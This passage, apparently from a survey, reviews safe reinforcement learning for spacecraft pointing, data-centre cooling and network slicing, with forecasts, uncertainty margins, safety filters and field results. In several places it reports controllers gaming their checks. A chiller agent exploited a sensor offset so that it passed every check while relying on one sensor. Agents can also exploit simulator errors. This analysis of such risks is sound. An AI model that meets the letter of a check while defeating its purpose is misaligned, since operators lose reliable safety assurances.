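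Flight tests have so far concentrated on pointing, which is easier to learn than flying around and less dangerous to get wrong. *LeLaR* (2025) describes the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, a program that turns a satellite to a chosen direction, which had trained entirely in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 203 papers, reports that the controller came within 1° on every axis in all seven trials on the nanosatellite InnoCube, while the satellite's standard controller did so in three. The review finds that most of the evidence in the field still comes from simulation. In one earlier attempt, on the European Space Agency's satellite OPS-SAT, the team tested the surrounding software in orbit but never ran the AI algorithm there.

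*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes the flight most similar to the inspection task. A neural network on a small satellite had to keep a sensor within 30° of a chosen direction and at least 45° away from the Sun. As the Sun approached that direction, the network turned the sensor away. After about 1,250 seconds the sensor was more than 30° from the chosen direction, but it never came within 45° of the Sun. A separate monitoring program, trained on simulations, began predicting the pointing failure about 350 seconds before it happened.

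After the flight, the team ran ground tests with the satellite's actual starting position, and the results closely matched the flight. Tests on the flight processor before launch had exposed an error in how the software calculated pointing commands. The network had learned the Sun limit in training, so these results don't show what a safety filter would do in orbit. Hobbs and colleagues leave the filter's performance to a later paper.

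Filters for closer and riskier work have so far been tested only in simulation. Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, simulate a craft that approaches a tumbling object and grasps it with a robot arm. They base their safety zones, including a cone-shaped corridor that the craft must stay inside as it approaches, on European Space Agency guidelines for close operations. Three filters correct the commands for the craft's movement, orientation and arm, in that order. Each later filter takes the earlier corrected commands as given, so it can allow for how a push on the craft also moves the arm.

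## Keeping servers from overheating in a data centre

The temperature limit hardly affected the simulated spacecraft, but it is the main safety requirement in a data centre. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and a server that gets too hot slows down, switches itself off or wears out early. Cooling accounts for 30% to 40% of a typical data centre's energy use, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). An agent that runs the cooling is therefore rewarded for using less energy, and the easiest way to do that is to let the servers get warmer.

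### How heat leaves the servers

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical air-cooled hall. Each row of servers has a cold aisle on one side and a hot aisle on the other. Air flows from the cold aisle through the servers into the hot aisle, and a barrier keeps the hot and cold air from mixing. Air-handling units take in the hot air, cool it over coils of cold water and blow it back into the cold aisle. The warmed water goes to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, and cooling towers outdoors release the heat by evaporation.

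On the server floor, an agent can set the fan speed and water valve of each air-handling unit. In the chiller plant, it can set the temperature and flow of the water and how many chillers, pumps and cooling towers run. It can't control the weather or, usually, the servers' workload.

The heat $q$ that air carries away each second depends on the air's density $\rho$, its heat capacity $c$, the flow $\dot V$ and the number of degrees $\Delta T$ by which it warms:

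$$q = \rho\, c\, \dot V\, \Delta T$$

A rack that uses 10 kW and warms the air by 10°C needs about 0.83 m³ of air per second. With half the flow, the air would warm by 20°C. An agent can often get the same cooling from less air if the air is colder. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower cuts its power use by 27%, but the chillers use more power to make the colder water needed to cool the air.

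### Where to measure "too hot"

| Place | Usual source of the limit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Chip maker | The chip protects itself by slowing down or switching off, which interrupts work |
| Air entering a server | Industry guidelines or a contract | Temperatures differ from rack to rack |
| Cold aisle | Data-centre operator | A few sensors can miss a hot spot |
| Air leaving a cooling unit | Control settings | Racks further away may be warmer |
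| Chilled water | Cooling engineers | Water can be cold even if too little air reaches the servers |

The usual reference for the temperature of air entering a server is the guidelines from ASHRAE, a US-based society of heating and cooling engineers. ASHRAE recommends 18–27°C. It also lists wider allowable ranges, from 15–32°C for class A1 to 5–45°C for class A4, the most tolerant. In 2021 it added a narrower recommended range of 18–22°C for densely packed, high-power servers.

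The recommended range also appears in contracts. In the data centre studied in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the service agreement requires 18 to 27°C at the server inlets and a relative humidity of 30% to 60%. A contract that states the temperature range without any allowance makes it an instantaneous constraint, even though a few minutes at 28°C would probably not damage a server.

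In the hall that Lazic and colleagues studied, the existing controllers regulated the air leaving each cooling unit. The temperature of the cold aisle matters more for the servers, but it responds more slowly and depends on several units at once, so the engineers had used the air leaving each unit as a proxy. The researchers' controller regulates the cold aisle directly. It uses the median of each local group of sensors so that one broken sensor can't distort the result, but a median can also hide a real hot spot. If five neighbouring sensors read 24, 24, 25, 25 and 31°C, the median is 25°C.

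### Why the limit has to apply to a forecast

Suppose a hall has 2,000 m³ of air at 20°C and 100 racks that weigh a tonne each and together use 1 MW. If the cooling stops and only the air absorbs the heat, the air reaches 27°C in 17 seconds. If the metal in the racks warms at the same rate as the air, the air takes about six minutes to reach 27°C. The real time is between these two.

Stored heat also delays recovery. Racks, walls and the water in the pipes stay warm for a while after the agent turns up the cooling, and a chiller needs time to start. If the temperature is rising by 0.2°C a minute and extra cooling takes ten minutes to have an effect, the hall will warm by another 2°C whatever the agent does. To stay below 27°C, the agent must act at 25°C. The delay has the same effect as a car's braking distance, so the constraint has to cover the temperatures that will follow from an action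 $a$:

$$\max_{0\le k\le H}\ \hat T_{t+k}(a) \le 27\ °\text{C}$$

Here $\hat T$ is the forecast temperature and $H$ is the horizon, or how far ahead the agent looks. The controllers in *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) look one hour ahead in five-minute steps. A short horizon can miss the delayed effects of an action, while a long one makes the forecast less certain.

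### What Google announced and what it published

Google (2016) announced in a blog post that machine learning from DeepMind, its AI company, had reduced the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Neural networks trained on past sensor data predicted the data centre's power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the building's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would not push them beyond the operating limits. Human operators then carried out the recommendations.

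Two years later the system controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the system chose new settings every five minutes and discarded any action in which it had low confidence. The remaining actions had to pass a check against the operators' list of limits and another by the local control system against its own limits. Operators could take over at any time, and if the agent broke a limit, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state. The reported improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they gave up some savings by keeping the agent within a narrow operating range.

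Both texts are company blog posts, and neither gives the temperature limits, the number of violations or how the comparison allowed for weather. In the 2016 post, the company promised a publication about the method, but *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which describes a similar algorithm, still cites the 2018 post as its source for the data-centre system.

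Google did publish research on another part of the cooling. Lazic and colleagues controlled the fans and valves on a server floor with many dozens of air-handling units. They first varied the settings at random for three hours, in small steps and within a range that past records suggested was safe. They then used the results to fit a linear model of how temperatures and air pressures respond to the settings. Their controller uses the model to plan a sequence of settings, applies the first and plans again 30 seconds later, a method known as model-predictive control.

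This controller has hard limits on the fans and valves but not on the temperature. It penalises the squared deviation from a target temperature, so to keep the temperature below a limit, an operator has to set the target far enough below that limit to allow for deviations. In 86% of the data, the cold-aisle temperature was within 0.25°C of its target and the air pressure was similarly close to its target.

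Under comparable conditions, a model trained on a week of the old controllers' records led to about 7% higher costs than one trained on the three hours of random changes, because the old controllers had hardly varied their settings. The new controller cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9% compared with the old ones. It ran for only about a day in each configuration, and Lazic and colleagues say that a precise figure would require longer tests.

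### Writing down what facility managers know

Luo and colleagues explain much more fully how a safety requirement becomes a constraint in this field. DeepMind and Google ran the experiments with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. Their agent controlled the chiller plants of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Neither site is a data centre, and cooling demand at both changes more often than in Google's data centres.

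Every five minutes the agent received 50 sensor readings and chose 12 settings, including the water temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps in use. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. It had to respect 59 limits on actions and 24 on observations.

A program can check a limit on an action before sending the command. For example, each chiller's target temperature had to be between 40 and 52°F (4.4 and 11.1°C). A limit on an observation applies to a future sensor reading, such as a water temperature that must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C), so checking it requires a forecast. The researchers guaranteed that actions would stay within their limits, but small violations of the observation limits were tolerable.

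Getting the limits right took a lot of work. Facility managers could easily look at a situation and say whether something was wrong, but they had never had to list every rule in advance, let alone as mathematics. Some rules turned out to be complicated:

$$t_1 \le \min\Big(h_3,\; 3 + \max\big(h_1,\, \min\big(l_1,\; l_1 + \tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1 - l_2)\big)\big)\Big)$$

Here $t_1$ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either measurements or values chosen by the managers. If $h_1$ is lower than $l_1$, the permitted temperature falls steadily from $l_1$ to $h_1$ as the reading $o_1$ moves from $l_2$ to $h_2$. The rule then adds an allowance of 3 degrees and caps the result at $h_3$.

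The first list of limits was too strict. Sometimes it ruled out every action, and the team had to find out which limits conflicted. The researchers also compared the agent's choices with those of the old rule-based controller. They found that the old controller took useful actions that the limits ruled out for the agent, and that it sometimes broke the observation limits as well. Trane and the researchers therefore relaxed several limits.

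Luo and colleagues also considered penalties but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. They couldn't guarantee that the agent would always meet the observation limits, because forecasts of the weather and of a building's cooling demand are uncertain. They settled for an agent that meets the limits whenever its forecasts are correct, with a margin for when they aren't.

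### Discarding actions that come too close to the limit

The forecasts come from ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each proposed action, every network predicts the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each constrained sensor will reach in the next 15 minutes. The forecast $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, and their standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much the predictions differ.

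The agent generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the limits on actions. It then keeps an action $a$ only if the forecast plus a margin stays within the limit $u$ for every constrained sensor:

$$\mu_a + \alpha\,\sigma_a \le u$$

For a lower limit, the agent subtracts the margin instead. The factor $\alpha$ sets how cautious the agent is. The table shows the rule for an invented limit of 27°C. The values in the last column hold if forecast errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

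| Forecast | Uncertainty | With factor 1 | With factor 2 | Chance of exceeding 27°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.0°C | 0.4°C | 26.4°C, keep | 26.8°C, keep | 0.6% |
| 26.0°C | 0.6°C | 26.6°C, keep | 27.2°C, discard | 4.8% |
| 26.5°C | 0.6°C | 27.1°C, discard | 27.7°C, discard | 20% |

With a factor of 2, the agent rejects the second action, even though both have the same forecast, because the networks' predictions for it vary more. If we assume a normal distribution, the rule is a chance constraint for each forecast. With a factor of 2, it discards actions that have more than a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit, and with a factor of 1, those with more than a 16% chance. Luo and colleagues used a factor of 1.

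The real chance of a violation may be higher, because disagreement between the networks reflects only part of the possible error. All ten learn from the same data, so a faulty sensor or an unfamiliar heatwave can make them all wrong in the same direction while $\sigma$ stays small.

The agent usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a margin for uncertainty to that prediction too. In 5% of cases, it tries a promising action whose energy use is less certain, to collect new data. These experiments must pass the same temperature check.

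An early version of the networks learned to ignore the actions. It forecast nearly the same temperature for every action, so it couldn't separate safe actions from unsafe ones, and the check would have been almost useless. This happened because the old controller had kept many settings constant, which let the networks predict its records well from the sensor readings alone. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem. The researchers found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the forecast with what engineers expected. They then gave each part of the model only the inputs relevant to it and trained the model solely on data from the agent's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

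The 15-minute horizon was also too short for deciding whether to turn off a chiller. To protect the equipment, chillers were not to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the agent would have had to predict whether the remaining chillers could provide enough cooling for the next two hours. The team instead replaced the networks for this decision with fixed rules based on engineers' knowledge and past data.

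Even a correct forecast only predicts a sensor reading, which can differ from the true temperature. In one case, the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which was subject to a 45°F limit. The networks had learned this difference, so the agent set the chillers to 47°F to get exactly 45°F at the main sensor. This saved energy but made the plant's safety depend on the main sensor. If that sensor had been the inaccurate one, the agent would have made the water too warm while passing every check.

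### Returning control, and what the agent saved

The plant accepted the agent's commands only after an operator flipped a switch. The old rule-based controller took over again automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a software fault or conflicting limits. Either company could also return control to the old controller manually, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the agent could resume.

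To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between the agent and the old controller for three months at each site. They left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It met the observation limits about as often as the old controller. Engineers had tuned the old controller before the tests, so the savings might be larger compared with an average plant.

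The agent saved least in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs close to its capacity and the agent has little choice. The tests took place largely outside the extremes of summer and winter, so they provide little evidence about a heatwave. The researchers could not switch off individual parts of the system to compare results, so they could not tell how many violations the uncertainty margin prevented.

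### Two thousand hours in a working data centre

Evidence from working data centres is still scarce. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that it lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. Zhan and colleagues have provided some of it. In 2024 their agent ran for more than 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China, where it set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units. The operator let it control four units per room at first, then six, and finally all of them.

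The agent learned entirely from past records, without a simulator or any trial and error in the server rooms. Its temperature limit of 25°C in the cold aisle is a penalty in the reward, not a constraint. Each sensor that reads a temperature $T$ subtracts a fixed weight times

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{\,T-25}\big)$$

This term is 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C, so the penalty begins below the limit and then grows by about 1 for every further degree.

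Zhan and colleagues report no violations and savings of 14% to 21% in the energy used by the air-cooling units relative to that used by the servers. In the first room, this ratio fell from about 4.4% to 3.4% when the agent controlled every unit, a saving of roughly 1% of the servers' energy. The ratio leaves out the chillers and pumps, which may have taken on some of the work because the agent tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further.

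The highest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing tests in late October and November with conventional control in May. Comparisons between neighbouring days in May showed savings of 14% to 18%.

The absence of violations is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the conventional controllers also kept the cold aisles below 25°C in a pair of 14-day tests. The limit may seldom have been hard to meet. A smaller test with 22 servers and one cooling unit was more demanding. The researchers lowered the limit to 22°C and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Two other learning methods saved energy but exceeded the limit, while the new agent stayed within it throughout.

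### Trying actions in a simulated copy of the plant

Operators can also test an action in a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with sensor data from the real plant. Zhang and colleagues, from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, propose a safety filter that uses one. Several trained policies each suggest an action. The twin simulates the results, and if an action would break a limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe one. The system then picks the best candidate, and a human expert can approve it, change it or choose a more cautious strategy.

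The researchers built a digital twin of a real data centre and trained agents in it. An agent that controlled only the air units cut energy use by 3.08% compared with conventional rules, and one that also set the chilled-water temperature cut it by 4.09%. Both kept the server inlets between 18 and 27°C throughout. The second agent chose colder water, which raised the chillers' energy use but reduced the flow the pumps had to provide.

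All of these results come from the twin, where the agents had also trained. The agents can learn to exploit any error in the twin, and neither the safety check nor the final score will reveal that error. The twin's average errors were between 0.5% and 2.9% for six quantities, including chiller power and the temperature of the air returning to the cooling units. The six don't include the temperature at the server inlets, which is what the contract limits. An uncertainty margin like the one in the Trane experiments could absorb some of the twin's error, but someone would first have to measure that error at the inlets.

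### Liquid cooling

Removing the same amount of heat with the same rise in coolant temperature takes about 3,500 times as much air as water by volume. A 100 kW rack that warms its coolant by 10°C needs 2.4 litres of water or more than 8 m³ of air a second. Operators of powerful AI servers and supercomputers therefore often pipe liquid directly to the chips. The temperature limit then applies to the liquid, and ASHRAE classifies this equipment separately by the warmest water it must accept, such as 32°C or 45°C.

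Liquid cooling leaves less time to react if the flow stops. A 1,000 W chip attached to 1 kg of copper warms by about 2.6°C a second without coolant, or 30°C in 12 seconds. An agent that acts every five minutes is too slow to prevent overheating, so the chip's own protection has to do it. The agent can still control slower quantities, such as the temperature of the water supply.

Most of the work on such agents takes place in simulation. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses a simulated copy of the liquid cooling at a supercomputing site. *LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for training and comparing controllers, comes with a plan for moving them into real plants in four stages:

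1. Train the agent and develop its safety checks in simulation.
2. Test it on a small physical cooling system.
3. Run it in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where it receives live data and the operators record its decisions without carrying them out.
4. Give it supervised control of a few non-critical systems, then gradually more.

Shadow mode carries no risk to the servers, and it can reveal missing data, software faults and decisions that would break a limit on actions. It can't confirm how the agent's actions would have affected temperatures, because the temperatures result from the old controller's actions, so those effects remain predictions until the fourth stage.

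### When no setting is cool enough

All these methods choose among available actions, but in a heatwave there may be no action that keeps the servers cool. Chillers must release their heat outdoors, which gets harder as the air warms. According to *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026), more than half of the world's data-centre capacity is at risk from rising temperatures, heatwaves, drought and water stress.

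In June 2026, during record heat, the chillers failed at a data centre on the grounds of Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England. The failure disrupted digital services, and the hospital declared a critical incident. It postponed some planned appointments and procedures and warned visitors that the building was very hot, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте*, 2026).

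If the chillers fail, fans and pumps can still move heat, and cooling towers can release some of it. But evaporation can't cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which depends on the temperature and humidity of the outside air. If the servers need colder water than that, no agent that controls only the cooling can satisfy the temperature constraint. Switching to a fallback controller doesn't help, because it relies on the same broken chillers.

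The constraint becomes feasible again only if the servers produce less heat. Suppose the 1 MW hall described above loses 40% of its cooling. The 400 kW of heat no longer being removed warms the hall from 20 to 27°C in about 15 minutes at most. By then the operator must have shut down or slowed enough servers to cut their power use by 400 kW. At a hospital, those servers may hold patients' records or run the appointment system.

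Large cloud companies can face the same problem. In July 2026, power and cooling failures at a data centre in the Netherlands disrupted one zone of Google's cloud service for 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* (2026). Because fifteen minutes is too short to ask every department which of its programs can wait, an operator can prepare for such failures by ranking the computing jobs in advance and letting a controller stop the least important ones.

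## Guaranteeing quality of service in a mobile network

Mobile operators ration capacity because every phone and machine in range of a base station shares the same radio spectrum. Most customers get whatever capacity is available. Others pay for a promised quality of service, which means the speed, delay and reliability of their connection. A factory, for example, may need its robots to receive every command within a few milliseconds.

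Network slicing lets one physical network carry all these services. The operator divides the network into virtual networks called slices, each with its own share of the radio spectrum, cables and servers. The contract for a slice, called a service level agreement, sets limits such as a maximum delay, a minimum throughput (the data delivered per second) and a minimum reliability.

Fixed shares are wasteful, because each slice needs enough capacity for its busiest moment. An agent can instead change the shares every few minutes, or several times a second. Its usual task is to use as few resources as possible while every contract holds:

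$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\sum_i\sum_k a_{i,k}(t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{delay}_i \le Y_i \ \text{ and }\ \sum_i a_{i,k}(t)\le Z_k$$

Here $a_{i,k}$ is the share of resource $k$ that slice $i$ receives, $Y_i$ is the delay limit in the slice's contract, and $Z_k$ is the total amount of resource $k$. Unlike the second condition, the first can be interpreted in several ways, some much more demanding than others.

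### One promise, several constraints

Suppose a contract says that delay must not exceed 10 ms. A base station can send 1,000 packets of data a second on average, and 800 arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, packets arrive at random moments and the time to send each one also varies randomly. With a sending rate $\mu$ and an arrival rate $\lambda$, the delay from arrival to the end of sending follows two formulas:

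$$\text{mean delay} = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}, \qquad P(\text{delay} > d) = e^{-(\mu-\lambda)d}$$

The mean delay is 5 ms, half the 10 ms limit, but 13.5% of packets exceed the limit and 1% take longer than 23 ms. The network therefore meets the limit on average but not at the 99th percentile, the delay that 99% of packets stay within.

| Meaning of "at most 10 ms" | Most arrivals a second at the present capacity | Capacity needed for 800 arrivals a second |
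|---|---|---|
| On average | 900 | 900 |
| For 99% of packets | 540 | 1,260 |
| For 99.999% of packets | None | 1,950 |

In the last row, even a packet that arrives at an empty queue is too likely to take more than 10 ms to send. No capacity can guarantee the limit for every packet, because sending times in this model have no upper bound. An agent rewarded for saving resources will satisfy its constraint under whichever reading requires the least capacity, so the constraint's wording determines whether the operator needs capacity for 900 packets a second or for 1,950.

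A limit on a percentile is also harder to divide among the parts of a network than a limit on an average. Data crosses the radio network, the cables behind it and the operator's core network, and a separate program often manages each part. If a packet passes through two of the queues above, its mean delay is 10 ms, the sum of the two means. Its 99th percentile is 33 ms, which is less than the sum of the two 99th percentiles, 46 ms, because few packets have a long delay in both queues. An operator that split a 33 ms limit into two limits of 16.5 ms would therefore pay for capacity it didn't need.

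In *Odin*, Cheng, Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) use a method that learns how to split the contract between parts of the network, since the program that divides it has no information about how each part manages its resources. The method tries a split, collects feedback from each part and uses it to choose the next split. They report that it satisfied contracts up to 45% better than the methods they compared it with.

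### Limits to compute and limits to learn

*CLARA* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) divides the constraints on a sliced network into cumulative and instantaneous ones. Instantaneous constraints are either explicit, meaning that a program can check them in advance, or implicit, meaning that it can't. The limit on total bandwidth is explicit because the agent can add up its allocations before making them. The limit on delay is implicit because delay depends on radio conditions, the queue left over from the previous step and packets not yet sent, so the agent has to learn from data how its choices affect it.

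The researchers simulated a base station with 100 Mbit/s to share among three slices. One carried video, another phone calls, and the third large, urgent files for a few users. Every second, the agent received the number of users in each slice and chose how to divide the bandwidth. Unlike in the usual task, its reward was total throughput, so it had no reason to leave bandwidth unused.

| Requirement | Kind of constraint |
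|---|---|
| The slices' bandwidths add up to at most 100 Mbit/s | Instantaneous, explicit |
| Each slice's average delay in each second stays below a limit | Instantaneous, implicit |
| A slice's total dissatisfaction over the run stays below a limit | Cumulative |

Dissatisfaction is the share of demand that a slice doesn't receive. With bandwidth $b$ and demand $t$, it is $1 - \min(b,t)/t$.

For the cumulative limits, CLARA adds a logarithmic barrier to the reward. If $J_i$ is the expected total of cost $i$ and $\omega_i$ is its threshold, the agent maximises

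$$\text{reward} + \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i \log(\omega_i - J_i)$$

The barrier term is zero when the remaining margin $\omega_i - J_i$ is 1. It subtracts $2.3/\tau$ from the objective at a margin of 0.1 and $6.9/\tau$ at 0.001. As the margin shrinks to zero, the penalty grows without limit, so no reward can outweigh it. The penalty also starts before the agent reaches the threshold, whereas a Lagrange multiplier rises only after a violation.

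A large $\tau$ lets the agent use nearly all of its allowance but makes training unstable near the limit, so CLARA starts with a small $\tau$ and raises it whenever the policy settles. The best policy under the barrier earns at most $m/\tau$ less reward than the best policy that meets all $m$ limits. With three limits and a $\tau$ of 30, the difference is at most 0.1. The barrier works only if training with it starts from a policy that already meets every limit. CLARA finds such a policy in an earlier training phase by reducing the constrained quantities one at a time, and it can break limits during that phase.

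To enforce the instantaneous limits, a final layer replaces a forbidden allocation with the nearest permitted one. The bandwidth rule needs only a formula that turns any three numbers into shares adding up to 100%. For delay, a second neural network learns to predict the delay each allocation would cause.

Standard reinforcement learning achieved slightly more throughput than CLARA but far exceeded the cumulative limits, even with the correcting layer added. CLARA met those limits, and both CLARA and the standard method with the layer came closest to satisfying the delay limits. The layer evidently helps with the delay limits and the barrier with the cumulative ones, and the task needed both. The delay limit was mild, though, because it applied to an average over one second. In the queue described above, that average covers 800 packets and would be close to 5 ms even though about eight of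 them took longer than 23 ms.

### Learning first in a simulator, then on a network

SafeSlicing is one of the few systems of this kind that kept learning outside a simulator. In *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks*, Liu, Choi and Han (2021) built a small 4G network in a laboratory with three phones, a base station, a network switch and a server with a graphics processor. The phones ran an app that sent images to the server, which identified the objects in them. Three network slices carried different versions of the app, ranging from large images with little computing to small images with a lot of computing.

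The agent controlled the radio capacity in each direction, the cable bandwidth and the server's processor. It had to keep each app's average delay, including computing time, at or below 0.6 s and leave 20% of every resource for ordinary customers. The researchers picked 0.6 s because their equipment could achieve it under the test traffic.

Training had three stages:

1. The researchers trained a "constraint network", a small neural network that converts any proposal into an allocation within the 80% limit. Simply cutting oversized proposals down to 80% would turn many different proposals into the same allocation, and the agent would learn nothing from trying them. Without any correction, proposals added up to as much as 260% of capacity.
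2. The agent practised for 200 simulated days in a model of the network. Each slice was a queue, and its speed came from measurements on the real equipment.
3. The agent continued on the laboratory network for another 100 episodes, each standing for a day with a decision every 15 minutes. A Lagrange multiplier for each slice enforced the delay limit in both of the last two stages.

The third stage was necessary because the simulator underestimated delays. Under one trained policy, 90% of delays were below 0.73 s in simulation but only 62% on the equipment. The next table compares the results after all the training with those of two other methods.

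| Result | SafeSlicing | Multipliers without the constraint network | Fixed penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average resource use | 34.3% | 42.8% | 47.1% |
| Average delay | 0.60 ± 0.03 s | 0.70 ± 0.25 s | 0.71 ± 0.16 s |
| Allocations over the 80% limit | 0% | 12.7% | 12.4% |

SafeSlicing used the fewest resources and was the only method to bring the average delay down to the limit. But it left no slack, because the delay ranged from 0.57 to 0.63 s, with the limit in the middle, as expected of an agent rewarded for every resource it saves. The researchers count a 5% deviation as acceptable under the contract. The paper mentions limits at the 90th and 95th percentiles as possible contracts, but the experiment limited only the average.

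The explicit limit held from the start of online learning, but the agent had to learn to meet the delay limit on the live equipment. At one decision every 15 minutes, 100 episodes would take an operator more than three months, and customers would have slower service than promised for part of that time.

### Hard and soft limits in work since 2025

*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) tries to keep delay within a limit by checking each decision in advance. Its simulated base station serves video, phone calls and virtual-reality games, with game traffic taken from real recordings. Every 100 ms, the agent proposes how to divide the radio capacity, and a learned model predicts the resulting delay. If the predicted delay is over the limit, a safety layer picks the closest division whose predicted delay is within it. The long-term limit is included only as a term in the agent's reward.

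The method reduced violations of the instantaneous limit by up to 93% compared with the other methods. An agent trained with multipliers did well under familiar conditions but adapted poorly when the traffic or the limit changed.

The delay model's typical error was 4.4 ms, while the limits for games were 10 ms and 5 ms. SafeSlice adds no safety margin for this error. If an operator added a margin equal to the typical error, as in the chiller experiments, a 5 ms limit would rule out every allocation with a predicted delay above 0.6 ms. Nagib and colleagues suspect that the prediction error explains why their method did worse under the 5 ms limit, but they also report that a version with perfect predictions performed about the same overall. The error is an average over delays of up to 50 ms, so it may be smaller near the limits.

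*Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines hard limits at every step, such as the distance between drones, with soft limits over a longer period, such as an energy budget. The method handles the soft limits with an ordinary multiplier. For the hard limits learned by the agent, it adds a penalty on the square of the violation and keeps raising the penalty's weight.

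In the first of two simulations, five drones act as flying base stations. They have to send data to the ground, broadcast their positions to one another and stay 30 m apart. The table shows the results of 100 test runs.

| Result | No constraints | Multipliers | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance violations | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Successful broadcasts | 61% | 92% | 100% |
| Data sent to the ground | 65 Mbit/s | 65 Mbit/s | 50 Mbit/s |

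Keeping the drones safe reduced throughput by almost a quarter. The zero in the first row comes mostly from a fixed safety filter, which makes a drone hover when its next move would bring it too close to another. The simulated drones move 1 m at a time and can stop instantly, but a real drone needs room to brake.

The second simulation concerns an emergency base station that reaches four rescue teams behind rubble by bouncing its signal off a panel. The agent must keep every team's signal above a minimum strength relative to interference and noise while using as little power as possible. It met this requirement in all 100 test runs, using 9.96 W. An agent without the constraint mechanism used 6.75 W but met the requirement in only 81% of runs, and much of its reduction in power came from failing to provide the required signal.

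Peng and colleagues say their framework gives mathematical guarantees, but the proof assumes that any policy that meets a hard limit in total also meets it at each step on average. This assumption is close to what the proof should establish. No failures in 100 runs is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

A guarantee can also severely restrict transmission. Ibrahim and Nordin (2026), in *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy*, simulate 30 devices that share four channels. Before each transmission, a program checks whether the chosen devices would interfere with one another and removes some if they would. The controller also has a budget for risky proposals, and when the budget runs low, only one device may transmit at a time.

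Ibrahim and Nordin promise "minimal performance degradation" in their abstract, yet their controller delivered about 1,000 packets per run, compared with about 4,000 for an agent without checks. A version with the interference check but no budget delivered 2,300 to 2,700, and also carried out only schedules that had passed the check. Adding the budget therefore cut throughput by more than half without making any transmission safer. Ibrahim and Nordin deliberately chose a strict budget and note that a looser one would allow more traffic.

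### From simulation to operators' networks

The results for CLARA, SafeSlice, the drones, the rescue link and the 30 devices all come from simulation. *SlicePlanner* (2026), an AI agent, was also tested in simulation, on a single cell in November 2026. It checks whether a change is feasible before making it, then measures the effect and undoes the change if necessary.

Other systems run on laboratory networks. *RL-Loop* (2026) adjusts the processor capacity of a slice every second on a working 5G core network, but software imitates the phones and radio links. In *TriSLA*, Lisboa, Brunoo and Botho (2026) built a prototype that covers the radio, transport and core networks and estimates whether a new contract is feasible before the operator accepts it.

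Operators have begun to try AI agents on real networks. In February 2026, Nokia (2026) and Amazon Web Services announced a slicing system for live 5G networks. The first operators to explore it are Orange and du, from the United Arab Emirates. According to Converge Digest's *Nokia and AWS showcase agentic AI powered network slicing*, the system's agents combine information from the internet about events, weather and road traffic with the operator's own data. They monitor speed and delay continuously and change the slice settings to meet the contracts. Information about a concert could let an agent prepare before the crowd's phones connect. The technology chief of du calls the project a pilot "on a live network" in TelecomTV's *Nokia and AWS trial agentic AI network slicing with Orange and du*.

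A pilot shows that the software can run on such a network. Judging the constraints also requires knowing how often each slice exceeded its limits, over what period, and how often staff had to intervene. Some operators are starting with a less risky task. In June 2026, Telefónica's German operator and the technology supplier Blue Planet presented a proof of concept in which agents help design and set up slices, according to Computer Weekly's *Blue Planet, Telefónica unveil AI-powered 5G slicing design proof of concept* (2026).

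### What a delay limit leaves open

Even a contract that specifies an average or a percentile is incomplete unless it states the period over which delay is measured. Suppose a slice has a delay of 5 ms for 59 minutes and 200 ms for one minute. The average over the hour is 8.25 ms, which meets a 10 ms limit. The average over the 15 minutes that include the bad minute is 18 ms, which exceeds the limit.

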